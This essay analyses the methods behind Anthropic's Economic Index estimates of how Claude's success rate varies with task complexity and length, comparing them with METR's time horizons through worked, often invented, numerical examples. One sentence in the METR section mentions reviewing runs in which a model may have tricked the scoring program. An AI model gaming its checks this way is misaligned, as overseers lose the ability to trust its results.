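The June report also suggests that prompt schooling can class a complex request as simple, such as a request for a complicated app written in plain words. When people asked for apps and websites, Claude's responses took 1.7 more years of schooling to understand than the prompts did. The gap was 2.6 years for images and graphics, and about one year across all kinds of output. Work conversations that built apps also used more than three times as much text, including Claude's internal reasoning, as the median work conversation.

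The years of schooling needed to understand a prompt can also overstate how complex the task is. Prompts for academic papers required more than 16 years on average, and Claude's responses required no more than the prompts did. Anthropic suggests that such prompts often contain a draft or source material. If a student pasted in a thesis chapter and asked for a list of its headings, the request would therefore count as a college-level task.

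If hard tasks count as simple because they are plainly worded, and easy tasks count as complex because they involve scholarly material, success rates at the two ends of the scale will look closer than they should. The real effect of difficulty on success could then be larger than four points.

Anthropic found that Claude.ai users left slightly more decisions to Claude on tasks with more advanced prompts, while API users left it fewer decisions at every level of schooling. Heavily used API tasks at the highest levels of schooling included security analysis, software testing and code review, whereas Claude.ai users were more likely to have long sessions in which Claude explained things. Comparing the two platforms at the same level of schooling therefore partly means comparing different kinds of work.

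### Tasks that take longer

The published API figures fit a straight line if we assume that tasks of under an hour average about half an hour. On that line, success is 60% at half an hour and falls by 3.3 percentage points with each extra hour, reaching 50% at 3.5 hours and 45% at 5 hours.

For Claude.ai, Anthropic says only that success declines far more slowly than on the API and that the trend line would reach 50% at about 19 hours. If that line passes near the Claude.ai average of 67% at 3.1 hours, success falls by about one percentage point for each additional hour of task length, roughly a third of the API rate.

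The 19-hour figure is an extrapolation. The line is still above 50% where the data end, so Anthropic extended it until it fell to 50%. Even the last of the 20 dots would reach 19 hours only if one task in twenty averaged six times the mean length of a Claude.ai conversation. Anthropic discloses the extrapolation in the full report, but its shorter summary gives "around 19 hours" next to the API's 3.5 hours without mentioning it. A reader could easily conclude that Anthropic had observed Claude completing half of all 19-hour tasks.

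Because the Claude.ai line is nearly flat, small changes in it greatly shift the task length at which it reaches 50%. From the same starting point, a loss of 1.5 percentage points per hour would put that length at about 14 hours, and a loss of 0.8 points would put it at about 24. If a stricter judge had lowered the success rate by 5 points at every task length, the Claude.ai figure would drop from 19 hours to about 14, and the API figure from 3.5 hours to 2. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line would also change the figures.

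Anthropic explains the flatter Claude.ai line much as it explains the higher average there, by pointing out that chat users can work in steps and correct Claude along the way. This is plausible, and longer tasks give users more chances to do both.

The way Claude estimates task length may also flatten the line. In the prompt it published with the productivity study, Anthropic asks Claude how long a professional would need for "the tasks done by the Assistant", and the January version is nearly the same. The estimate may therefore depend on how much Claude did as well as on what the user wanted.

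Suppose the charity analyst wants a merged list of tenants, a letter to each of them and a summary for the trustees, which would take her six hours without AI. If Claude repairs her program, she goes on to ask for the letters and the summary, and the conversation counts as a six-hour success. If the repair fails, she gives up before mentioning them, and the conversation counts as a two-hour failure. Ambitious projects that fail early would then appear in the data as short tasks, lowering the success rate for short tasks and leaving mostly successes among the long ones. An API record contains only one response, so the user can't add tasks to it after a success.

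Anthropic promised in its summary to track how success changes with task length, but the main text of *Learning curves* has no new version of the graph. It does show that Claude.ai requests had become slightly simpler by February 2026. Average prompt schooling fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years, and average human-only time fell by about two minutes. On the January trends, these changes would raise the success rate by about 0.3 points, which is a small part of the roughly three-point rise between November and February.

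### Why the API average lies below its trend line

API records had an average human-only time of 1.7 hours and a success rate of 49%, but the API trend line is at about 56% at 1.7 hours. This is probably because the overall rate counts every record equally, whereas the trend line seems to count every O\*NET task equally, however many records it has. The invented figures below show how much the two averages can differ.

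| Task | Records | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting software errors | 9,000 | 45% |
| Sorting email | 900 | 60% |
| Booking appointments | 100 | 65% |
| Average over tasks | | 57% |
| Average over records | | 47% |

Software errors make up 90% of the records in this example but only a third of the tasks, so their low success rate lowers the average over records much more than the average over tasks.

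The length of the common tasks cannot explain the 7-point difference in the real data, because both figures are for 1.7 hours. Claude must have done worse on the common API tasks than on other tasks of the same length, unless it did very badly on the rare tasks that the graph leaves out. The ten most common tasks probably don't explain the whole difference. They made up 32% of API records, so if all other records had a success rate of 56%, the top ten would need a rate as low as 34% to bring the average down to 49%.

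This also affects the 3.5-hour figure. A line of best fit through individual records passes through their average, which here is 49% success at 1.7 hours. If that line slopes downwards, it crosses 50% before 1.7 hours. With the same slope as Anthropic's line, it would cross at about 1.4 hours.

Both ways of counting are legitimate, but for different purposes. The 3.5-hour figure describes how Claude does across many types of work, most of them uncommon. The lower figure is more useful to a company that wants to know how long a typical API request can be before Claude fails half the time. On Claude.ai the choice probably matters less, because the overall success rate of 67% is within the 66% to 70% range that Anthropic found across tasks.

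### How accurate are the time estimates?

Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates in two ways for the productivity study. It first asked Claude for the same estimates in different words, using 1,800 conversations that users had agreed to share. For example, one prompt referred to an "employee with appropriate skills" and another to a worker competent in the field. The answers agreed closely, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 on a logarithmic scale, where doubling a time counts the same for short and long tasks. This shows that the estimates are stable but not that they are accurate, since a model that always doubled the true time would also pass the test.

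To test how accurately Claude estimates task length, Anthropic used 1,000 software tasks from open-source projects. The developers had estimated how long each task would take and then recorded the actual time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only the title and description of each task, while the developers knew the code and had done similar work before. In the table, the rank correlation measures how well the estimates put the tasks in order of length. The other correlation also reflects how far apart the times were. Both would be 1 for perfect estimates.

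| Who estimated | Rank correlation with recorded time | Correlation on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten solved examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Anthropic concludes that Claude's estimates are only slightly worse than the developers' at indicating which tasks are longer. The rank correlations support this, but the correlations in the other column are less favourable to Claude. Squaring those gives the share of the variation that the estimates account for, which is 45% for the developers and 21% for Claude.

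Claude also overestimated how long short tasks take and underestimated long ones, so its estimates were too close together. Overall, it was more likely to guess too high. If it did the same with the API sample, the tasks varied in length more than the graph shows, and the success rate fell from 60% to 45% over a wider range of task lengths.

The test differed slightly from Claude's work for the Economic Index. In the test, Claude had to estimate how long software tasks take by giving a number without explanation. For the Index, it reads a whole conversation and writes a few sentences of reasoning before it answers. The extra information may improve its estimates, but nobody recorded how long the tasks in those conversations would have taken a person, which Anthropic lists as a limitation. There is no comparable test for work outside software, such as law or teaching.

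### How errors in the estimates change the slope

Random errors in the time estimates make a decline look flatter than it is. Suppose 100 tasks take 1 hour and Claude succeeds at 80% of them, while another 100 take 5 hours and it succeeds at 40%. The true success rate falls by 10 points per hour and reaches 50% at 4 hours.

Now suppose Claude mistakes a quarter of the short tasks for long ones and a quarter of the long tasks for short ones. The tasks it labels as 1 hour are then 75 short tasks and 25 long ones, with a success rate of 70%. Those it labels as 5 hours have a success rate of 50%. The measured decline halves to 5 points per hour, and success seems to reach 50% at 5 hours instead of 4, even though Claude judged every success and failure correctly.

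When the errors are unrelated to the true times and to success, a general formula applies:

measured slope = true slope × variance of true times ÷ (variance of true times + variance of errors)

If the errors have the same variance (a measure of how widely numbers spread) as the true times, the measured slope is half the true one.

Averaging over at least 100 records removes most of the random error for each O\*NET task, because estimates that are too high and too low largely cancel out. It doesn't remove mistakes that Claude repeats across a task's records, such as always overestimating how long a translation takes, and these still flatten a trend across tasks.

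Estimates that are too close together have the opposite effect. If Claude estimated 1.5 hours for every 1-hour task in the example and 3.5 hours for every 5-hour task, the same 40-point fall would happen over 2 hours instead of 4. Success would seem to fall by 20 points per hour and reach 50% at 3 hours. Claude's estimates in the software test had both faults, and their effects on the slope may partly cancel out.

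Anthropic deals with random error more carefully elsewhere in the January report. When it estimates how fast Claude use is evening out across US states, it warns that noise in the usage figures could distort the result and repeats the calculation with a method designed to correct for the noise. For the trends in success, the only precaution it mentions is the minimum of 100 conversations.

Another problem is that Sonnet 4.5 judged both how long each task would take and whether it succeeded, so its errors in the two judgments may be related. For example, 100 tasks might all take 3 hours, and 60 of them might succeed. Sonnet 4.5 might estimate 2 hours for some and 4 hours for others, tending to choose 4 when a conversation is full of complaints and failed attempts. If it put 40 successes and 10 failures at 2 hours, and 20 successes and 30 failures at 4 hours, the success rate would seem to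 fall from 80% to 40% as tasks got longer, even though they were all the same length.

Related errors can also hide a real decline. Suppose the analyst's two lists spell many tenants' names differently, so merging them properly would take a person a day. If Claude overlooks this, it may estimate an hour for the job and accept a merged list full of duplicates. A long task that failed would then count as a short one that succeeded.

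Grouping by O\*NET task does not solve either problem, because Claude may repeatedly misread the same type of work. Anthropic could reduce the risk by having a different model estimate the time from the user's requests, without seeing Claude's answers or the user's reactions.

### Countries and US states

When Anthropic compared places instead of tasks, success rates on Claude.ai were lower in countries where prompts took more schooling to understand, but higher in US states where they did.

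Anthropic suggests that people in more educated countries may attempt harder tasks and so fail more often, while education may not affect success within a more uniform country such as the United States. The data can't confirm this because they describe how prompts read, not how much education users had. For example, a state with many professional users could have both more technical prompts and people who are better at getting what they need from Claude.

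The link across US states disappeared when Anthropic controlled for nine other factors, including income per person, the share of work use and how much users left to Claude. This is only weak evidence that schooling has no effect. With nine controls and only about 50 states to compare, a modest effect would be hard to detect. Two of the controls, human-only time and whether users could have done the task alone, also reflect difficulty, so including them removes part of the difference that prompt schooling is supposed to capture.

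The country data also show that requests can be more complex when measured by schooling but simpler when measured by time. Anthropic found that in countries with more Claude use per person, prompts needed more schooling, but the tasks would take a person less time.

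## How much do users' choices and skill affect the success rate?

The success rate depends partly on users, who choose which tasks to bring, can correct Claude during a conversation, and vary in how good they are at getting what they need. In February 2026, people who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users, and most of that gap remained when Anthropic compared people doing the same kind of task. The choice of tasks may matter more, but its effect is unknown because Anthropic's records contain only the tasks people brought.

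### Which tasks people bring

People tend to bring Claude tasks they expect it to do well. For example, the office workers in a town might have 1,000 tasks that would each take ten hours, and Claude would succeed at 300 of them (30%). The workers have some idea of what Claude is good at, so they bring it 200 of the tasks, and it succeeds at 120 of those (60%).

| Ten-hour tasks (invented) | Number | Claude would succeed at | Success rate |
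|---|---|---|---|
| Brought to Claude | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Kept back | 800 | 180 | 22.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

Anthropic would see only the first row and report a 60% success rate, twice the rate for all ten-hour tasks. That figure is useful to a worker who wants to know how often people succeed at the long tasks they try, but an employer who plans to give Claude every ten-hour task should expect a success rate of 30%.

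Users' selection of tasks can also change how steeply success seems to fall. Suppose Claude would succeed at 70% of all one-hour tasks and 30% of all ten-hour tasks, but users choose much more carefully among the ten-hour ones. The measured rates might then be 72% and 60%, a fall of 12 points instead of 40.

Users choose which tasks to give Claude, which Appel and colleagues call a fundamental difference between their data and tests with a fixed set of tasks. They expect API customers to pick tasks that suit automation and chat users to pick tasks that benefit from back-and-forth. If users avoid tasks they expect to fail, the observed success rate is higher than it would be across all the tasks people might bring.

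Users also weigh the time a task takes to set up against the time a success would save, which can have the opposite effect. If it takes 5 minutes to explain a 20-minute task and check the result, trying Claude saves time on average only when it succeeds more than a quarter of the time. For a ten-hour task that takes an hour to explain and check, a success rate above one in ten is enough. People who think this way would accept lower chances of success on their longest tasks, making the measured decline steeper than the true one. Some may also do the easy tasks themselves and use Claude only when they are stuck.

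To measure how much users' choice of tasks affects the success rate, researchers would have to list everything a group of workers does in a week and give all of it to Claude. A study of about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations offers some indirect evidence. It was done by Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, one of the three outside groups in Anthropic's 2026 pilot. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly give AI low-stakes tasks, but Anthropic reports that over half of the conversations in the Stanford study involved tasks that affect other people or are hard to undo. Users therefore don't limit themselves to low-stakes requests, though a high-stakes task, such as writing a letter disputing a bill, can still be easy for Claude.

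### Why a better model may not raise the rate

When a model improves, users may bring it harder work. In the invented example below, every request belongs to the same O\*NET task, preparing reports.

| | Success on simple reports | Success on complex reports | Share of complex reports | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | 40% | One quarter | 70% |
| New model | 90% | 60% | Two thirds | 70% |

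A new model can be better at both simple and complex reports without raising the overall success rate, if users give it a larger share of complex ones. Appel and colleagues give this as a reason why stronger models might show no improvement on their graph of success against task length. Comparing the two models within one O\*NET task would not reveal the improvement, because simple and complex reports count as the same task.

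Some evidence suggests that users ask for more as models improve. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude estimated what the work in each session would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27% over the period. Success rates in sessions that produced code also rose, so harder requests did not cancel out the improvement. However, price is only a rough guide to difficulty, and Anthropic uses these estimates mainly to compare tasks.

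Requests can also get easier, as they did slightly in chat between November and February, so a change in the success rate between reports is a poor measure of how much Claude itself has improved.

### What a conversation adds

Chat users can split a task into steps, check each step and ask again when something is wrong. For example, suppose a job has five steps, and Claude has an 85% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. If Claude does all five at once and any error spoils the result, the job has a 44% chance of success. If the user checks every step and asks for a second try after each error, the chance rises to 89%. If she notices only half of the errors, it is 64%.

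Checking helps more on longer jobs. With ten steps, success drops to 20% without checking but only to 80% with perfect checking. This could explain why success declines more slowly in chat, but so could users' choice of tasks.

An experiment could separate the two. Researchers would give the same tasks to two randomly chosen groups and let only one group reply after Claude's first answer, so any difference in success would come from the conversation. Anthropic could also use its existing records to judge each chat after Claude's first answer and again at the end, although a user who planned to work in steps may have asked for only a small part of the job at first. The Economic Index reports make neither comparison.

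Comparing long conversations with short ones would be misleading. Some conversations are long because the user kept improving a good answer, and others because Claude kept failing. Length also depends on the kind of work. In its report on spring 2026, Anthropic sorted work conversations by the usual wage for the task, and the top third had 1.53 times as many turns as the bottom third.

The Stanford researchers found that friction between users and Claude was common and often productive, because it led people to clarify what they wanted and refine the result. This supports the idea that conversation helps, but the researchers did not compare the same tasks with and without conversation.

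Anthropic looked at Claude Code sessions that had run into trouble, such as an error, a failed test or a frustrated user. These sessions still ended in at least partial success 60% of the time when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, and about 80% of the time when the user was rated intermediate or better. Many early failures can evidently be fixed, but not every recovery is due to the user, because Claude Code can also run a test, detect a failure and repair the code without help.

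### Do people get better at using Claude?

In *Learning curves*, published in March 2026, Anthropic used three comparisons to estimate how much more often the longer-standing users of Claude.ai succeeded.

| Comparison | Advantage of longer-standing users |
|---|---|
| All conversations | About 5 percentage points |
| Same narrow task | About 3 points |
| Same task, with full controls | About 4 points |

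In its summary, Anthropic says that experienced users have a "10% higher success rate". This is a relative figure, since their average of 73.1% is about a tenth higher than the newer users' 66.7%. The averages differ by 6.4 percentage points, somewhat more than the 5 points in the first comparison, and Anthropic does not explain why the two gaps differ.

The second comparison uses fixed effects, a statistical method that gives each task its own baseline success rate, so experienced users get no credit for bringing tasks that everybody does well. The invented figures below show how this can shrink a gap from 5 points to 3.

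| | Experienced users | Newer users |
|---|---|---|
| Editing text | 60 conversations, 80% succeed | 50 conversations, 77% succeed |
| Fixing software | 40 conversations, 60% succeed | 50 conversations, 57% succeed |
| Both tasks | 72% succeed | 67% succeed |

Within each task, experienced users are 3 points ahead. The other 2 points of their lead come from asking for more editing, which is easier for Claude. Anthropic made this kind of comparison within O\*NET tasks and within the groups that Clio forms from users' requests, such as financial analysis and valuation of specific companies.

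The third comparison also controls for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work, coursework or personal use. Experienced users' advantage rises slightly, perhaps because they use Claude more in ways that lower success. For example, they use it for work more often, and work requests may be harder.

These controls may remove some real skill, because people can learn what Claude does well and when to pick a stronger model. Experienced users also go back and forth with Claude more and hand over whole tasks less, and Anthropic does not list this difference among its controls. Part of the 4-point advantage may therefore come from users checking and correcting Claude's work as they go.

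Newer users accounted for about half of the conversations, so even if they could close the whole 4-point gap by learning, the overall success rate would rise by only about 2 points.

### Did experienced users improve, or were they different from the start?

Anthropic suggests that people may learn by doing, but gives two other explanations. Early adopters may be more technical than later users. People who got poor results may also have stopped using Claude and so be missing from the February data.

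The second explanation can produce a gap even if nobody learns anything. Suppose 100 people sign up, and 50 of them succeed 80% of the time while the other 50 succeed 54% of the time, for an average of 67%. Six months later, half of the less successful group have given up. The remaining 75 people average 71%, which is 4 points higher than a new group with the original mix.

Anthropic replies that its controls rule out simple versions of these explanations, such as experienced users bringing different kinds of tasks, and that later data should separate the explanations more clearly. The controls account for differences between tasks much better than differences between people. If an accountant and a student both ask for a company valuation, the accountant will probably write a better request and spot more errors, even if she signed up recently.

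Following the same people over time would give a much better answer. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. A language model judged whether each conversation's main task was complete, and the study compared the first quarter of each user's active days with the last. Task completion rose by only 0–2%. The differences between more and less active users were about ten times as large and were present from the first conversations.

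This is evidence against learning as the main explanation for Anthropic's gap, but it comes from a different product with different users. About half or more of Bing Copilot requests were simple factual lookups, which leave users little to learn. The study also lasted only six months, so it could not show what people learn after that. Everyone in Anthropic's experienced group had signed up at least six months earlier.

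In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied how people worded their requests in about 140,000 sessions from 7,955 users of a public chatbot. Users generally settled into their own way of asking within a handful of sessions. Those who varied their wording more early on also kept using the chatbot for longer, so the people who stayed differed almost from the start from those who left. If Claude users form habits as quickly, most of those who signed up in November would have formed theirs by February, and learning to word requests would explain little of the gap between them and people who joined a year earlier.

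Habits can change, though. Zhu and colleagues found that users began experimenting again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to the stronger GPT-4. People who had used Claude for longer had seen more model releases, so they may have had more chances to rethink how they worked.

The outside studies in Anthropic's pilot cannot determine how much users' choices and skill affect the success rate. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that each study drew its own random sample from April and May, so researchers could not follow a person over time. METR, one of the three groups, is comparing how much time different Claude models save. Its early results suggest that newer models save more, which is evidence about the models rather than about users' skill.

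### Clearer prompts may also affect the judge

Claude again judged success in the February data, so experienced users may score higher partly because their conversations are easier to judge. If the charity analyst asks Claude to merge two lists, keep every tenant and remove duplicates, the judge can check those three requirements, but it has to guess what counts as success if she only asks Claude to "sort this out".

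A modest difference in how accurately the judge identified successes could account for the whole gap. Suppose Claude's true success rate was 65% in both groups, and the judge wrongly counted 30% of failures as successes in both. If it correctly counted 85% of newer users' successes and 91% of experienced users' successes, the measured success rates would be 66% and 70%.

Hicke and Tomlinson found a related problem with their own judge, GPT-4o-mini. It often confused a concretely stated task with a completed one, and many of the conversations it marked as incomplete contained no real task, such as one where the user had only typed "Hi". Two people who checked a sample agreed with the judge on only 52% and 39% of conversations, and with each other on 62%. The sample contained extra examples of the judge's rarer verdicts, and Hicke and Tomlinson estimate that the two would agree with the judge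 on 72% and 81% of ordinary conversations.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is stronger and may make this mistake less often. A clear prompt can also lower a user's score, because a judge with a list of requirements can more easily notice that Claude missed one.

### Knowing the subject

Users' knowledge of the subject may matter more than their skill with Claude. In the Claude Code study, Anthropic had Claude rate how much each user seemed to know about the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. An accountant who has never programmed in Python can still count as an expert if she knows exactly which accounting rules her program must enforce.

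This study measured success more strictly than the Economic Index. A "verified success" needed a favourable verdict from the judge and at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the request or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices achieved this in 15% of sessions, while users rated intermediate or above did so in 28% to 33%. Novices at least partly succeeded in 77% of sessions, compared with about 91% for the other users. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, subject, estimated value and month, and allowed for whether the user had a software job.

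Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, which suggests that a working knowledge of the subject provides most of the benefit. But Claude rated expertise from the same transcript it used to judge success, partly by looking at whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. When a session goes badly because the request was unusually hard, even a knowledgeable user may seem confused and receive a lower expertise rating.

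Occupation is less prone to this problem, although Claude had to infer occupation from the transcript too. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Managers did slightly better than software workers. Anthropic suggests they may be good at directing an agent, or may be more likely to tell Claude when they get what they asked for, which counts as evidence of success.

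## How do the results compare with METR's time horizons?

METR, an organisation that tests AI models on a fixed set of tasks, estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about 2 hours. Anthropic cites that figure alongside its own estimates of 3.5 hours for the API and 19 hours for Claude.ai. Both organisations found that success falls as tasks get longer. But they chose, timed and judged the tasks so differently that the similarity between 2 and 3.5 hours is weak evidence that either figure is right.

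### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) proposed time horizons because scores on AI tests are hard to relate to real work. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model succeeds in 50% of attempts. The model itself usually takes much less time than the human.

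METR starts with a fixed set of tasks, originally 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a result that a program can check. METR then hires skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They earned extra pay for speed or success, and an attempt counted as a failure if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours, according to emptysqua.re's *review measuring ai ability to complete long software tasks*.

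The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded at it. If one person takes 1 hour and another takes 4, the geometric mean is 2 hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is 2.5.

The model then attempts each task six times without human help. It can use tools and work through many steps, up to a limit. A program scores each result, and METR's staff review suspicious runs to check whether the model tricked the program instead of doing the task.

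Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = α − β × log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, and α and β are numbers chosen to fit the model's results. The odds of success are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), and each doubling of task length divides them by the same factor. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the odds are even, which happens when log₂(*t*) = α ÷ β.

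Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and its odds of success halve each time task length doubles. It succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks (odds of 4 to 1), 67% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks, 33% of four-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may always succeed at some of them and always fail at others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

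### The figures for Sonnet 4.5

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) includes two estimates for Sonnet 4.5 on the original tasks, because METR had changed the software it used to run its tests.

| Measure | Task length at 50% success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| METR, old testing software | 2.0 hours | 1.0 to 4.1–4.2 hours |
| METR, new testing software | 2.7 hours | 1.2 to 7.3 hours |
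| Anthropic, API | 3.5 hours | Not published |
| Anthropic, Claude.ai | About 19 hours, extrapolated | Not published |

The API figure is inside both of METR's intervals, so the gap between 2 and 3.5 hours could be due to chance. The Claude.ai figure is far outside them.

### What separates a test from ordinary use

METR's time horizon is probably shorter than a horizon for all kinds of work would be, because METR focuses on software, and Claude succeeded less often at software than at other requests on Claude.ai. It is hard to guess how much shorter. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so an average would depend heavily on the mix of tasks.

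But METR's tasks are tidier than real work, which raises its figure. A METR task comes with complete instructions, whereas the charity analyst might forget to tell Claude that some tenants appear under two names. METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. Real users, however, don't have to give Claude tasks they expect it to fail, which probably raises Anthropic's figures.

The two organisations also count long tasks differently. METR does not treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because they could be split among many people. Claude's time estimate covers all the work it did in a conversation. If a user asked for forty translations that would each take a person 15 minutes, Anthropic could record a ten-hour task, while METR would count a 15-minute task repeated forty times. Such conversations are a small minority overall but probably more common among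 the longest ones, and success on them would make Claude seem better at long tasks than it is.

Both methods may overstate task length by unknown amounts, which could skew the comparison in either direction. METR's testers lack the background of someone already on the project, so METR thinks its times are probably too long for an expert in the job. If a task takes a newcomer 2 hours and an insider 40 minutes, a 2-hour horizon based on newcomers' times would be 40 minutes based on insiders' times. Anthropic has Claude estimate how long a competent person would take rather than timing anyone, and Claude's estimates tended to be too high when Anthropic tested them on software tasks.

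Averaging the requests within each O\*NET task probably raises Anthropic's figure too. Suppose half of the requests for one kind of work take half an hour and the other half take 8 hours. The invented model with a 2-hour horizon succeeds at 80% of the short ones and 20% of the long ones, or 50% overall. The average length is 4.25 hours, so a graph of averages would show a horizon more than twice the true one.

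METR's scoring programs can catch wrong answers that look right, while Claude may miss them when it reads a conversation. This difference tends to raise Anthropic's success rates relative to METR's. But a program only checks what its author thought to test. A repair to the analyst's code might merge the lists correctly and still be too muddled for her colleagues to maintain. METR found that AI agents' performance drops substantially when it scores their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests, so users with high standards might have lower success rates than those METR reports.

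Human help should raise the Claude.ai figure relative to METR's, since METR's agents work alone. But METR's setup gives the model an advantage over the API sample, because an agent in METR's tests can run its program, read the error message and try again, whereas an API record contains a single response.

Simply trying again may not help much, though. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the model either always passed or always failed the task. If the runs had been independent, with chances of success that depended only on the model and the task's length, this would have happened in about 60% of the sets. A chat user probably helps more by pointing out the missing rows than by repeating the request.

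OpenAI's records of its own researchers suggest that human help matters most on long tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful tasks expected to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, which METR would not have allowed.

### A straight line or a logistic curve?

The 19-hour figure also depends on Anthropic's use of a straight line, on which each additional hour lowers success by the same number of points. On METR's curve, going from 1 hour to 2 lowers success much more than going from 18 to 19, because it doubles the length of the task.

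An example shows how large the effect can be. If the Claude.ai line passes through 67% at 3.1 hours and 50% at 19 hours, it loses about 1.07 points per hour. We can compare it with a logistic curve that has the same success rate and slope at 3.1 hours.

If the log odds fall by *b* for each unit of the natural logarithm of time, the curve falls at a rate of *b* × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *t* per hour, where *p* is the success rate and *t* is the task length in hours. Matching this rate to the slope of the straight line at 3.1 hours gives a *b* of about 0.15. The log odds are 0.71 at 67% success and zero at 50%, so the logarithm of time must rise by 0.71 ÷ 0.15, or about 4.7. That multiplies the task length by roughly 113, so the curve reaches 50% only near 350 hours.

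| Task length | Straight line | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 69% | 71% |
| 3.1 hours | 67% | 67% |
| 6 hours | 64% | 65% |
| 19 hours | 50% | 61% |
| 40 hours | 28% | 58% |
| 350 hours | Below zero | 50% |

Neither 19 nor 350 hours is a good estimate of what Claude can do. Between 1 and 6 hours, the two curves are never more than about 1.5 points apart, so judging errors of a few points could hide which one fits better. But at 40 hours they are 30 points apart. The straight line also gives a negative success rate for tasks longer than about 66 hours.

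The API figure is less sensitive because success reaches 50% within the range of the data. A logistic curve with the same level and slope as the API line at 1.7 hours, the average length of an API task, would reach 50% at about 4.9 hours. A logistic curve through 60% at half an hour and 45% at 5 hours would reach it at about 2.3 hours. Only the second curve happens to agree well with METR.

A comparison at 50% also hides a large difference in how often Claude fails at short tasks. METR also publishes an 80% horizon for the models it tests, and its curve always approaches 100% as tasks get shorter. Anthropic's lines never reach 80%, because even when extended to tasks that take no time, they reach only about 62% on the API and 70% on Claude.ai. Some requests probably fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as missing information, and the judge may wrongly fail others.

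### How firm are METR's own figures?

METR assumes that doubling the time a task takes humans always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at UC Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 with the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. They replaced METR's straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time with a spline, a curve whose slope can vary.

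The spline was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes was barely harder for the models than one that takes 3 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore requires much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases on METR's graph.

Nguyen and Fithian checked their approach by fitting it to some families of related tasks and predicting success on the others. It did better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the flexible and simple curves were nearly the same. Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 2 hours is well above the flat stretch, so a flexible curve would probably not change it much.

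They also warn that the relationship could bend again beyond the longest tasks in the set, which take about 30 hours. The trend that Anthropic extended to 19 hours could bend too.

Their review takes the human times as given, but those are uncertain too. METR could not get valid timings for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's figure instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Sonnet 4.5's horizon could then be anywhere from about 50 minutes to 4.7 hours. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

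The rate of progress was much more robust in that analysis. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all models equally leaves the ratios between them unchanged. ErnestScribbler could not rule out a bias from METR giving the harder tasks to stronger people.

METR revised its task set two weeks after Anthropic's report came out. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, often because a description was confusing or the scoring was faulty. The number of tasks of at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR did not publish a new figure for Sonnet 4.5 at that point. If Sonnet 4.5's horizon had risen as much as GPT-5's, it would have been about 3.2 hours, almost the same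 as Anthropic's API figure.

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. A change of this size is small compared with the confidence intervals, but large enough to close or open a gap like the one between 2 and 3.5 hours.

### Do the two measures support each other?

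Both sets of results show models succeeding less often on longer tasks. Anthropic had Claude estimate both task length and success, so Claude's errors could have produced a decline that wasn't real. METR found a decline too, but it timed people on most of its tasks and scored the results by program. Since computer and mathematical tasks made up about half of Anthropic's API sample, METR's finding is useful evidence that at least part of the decline in that sample is real.

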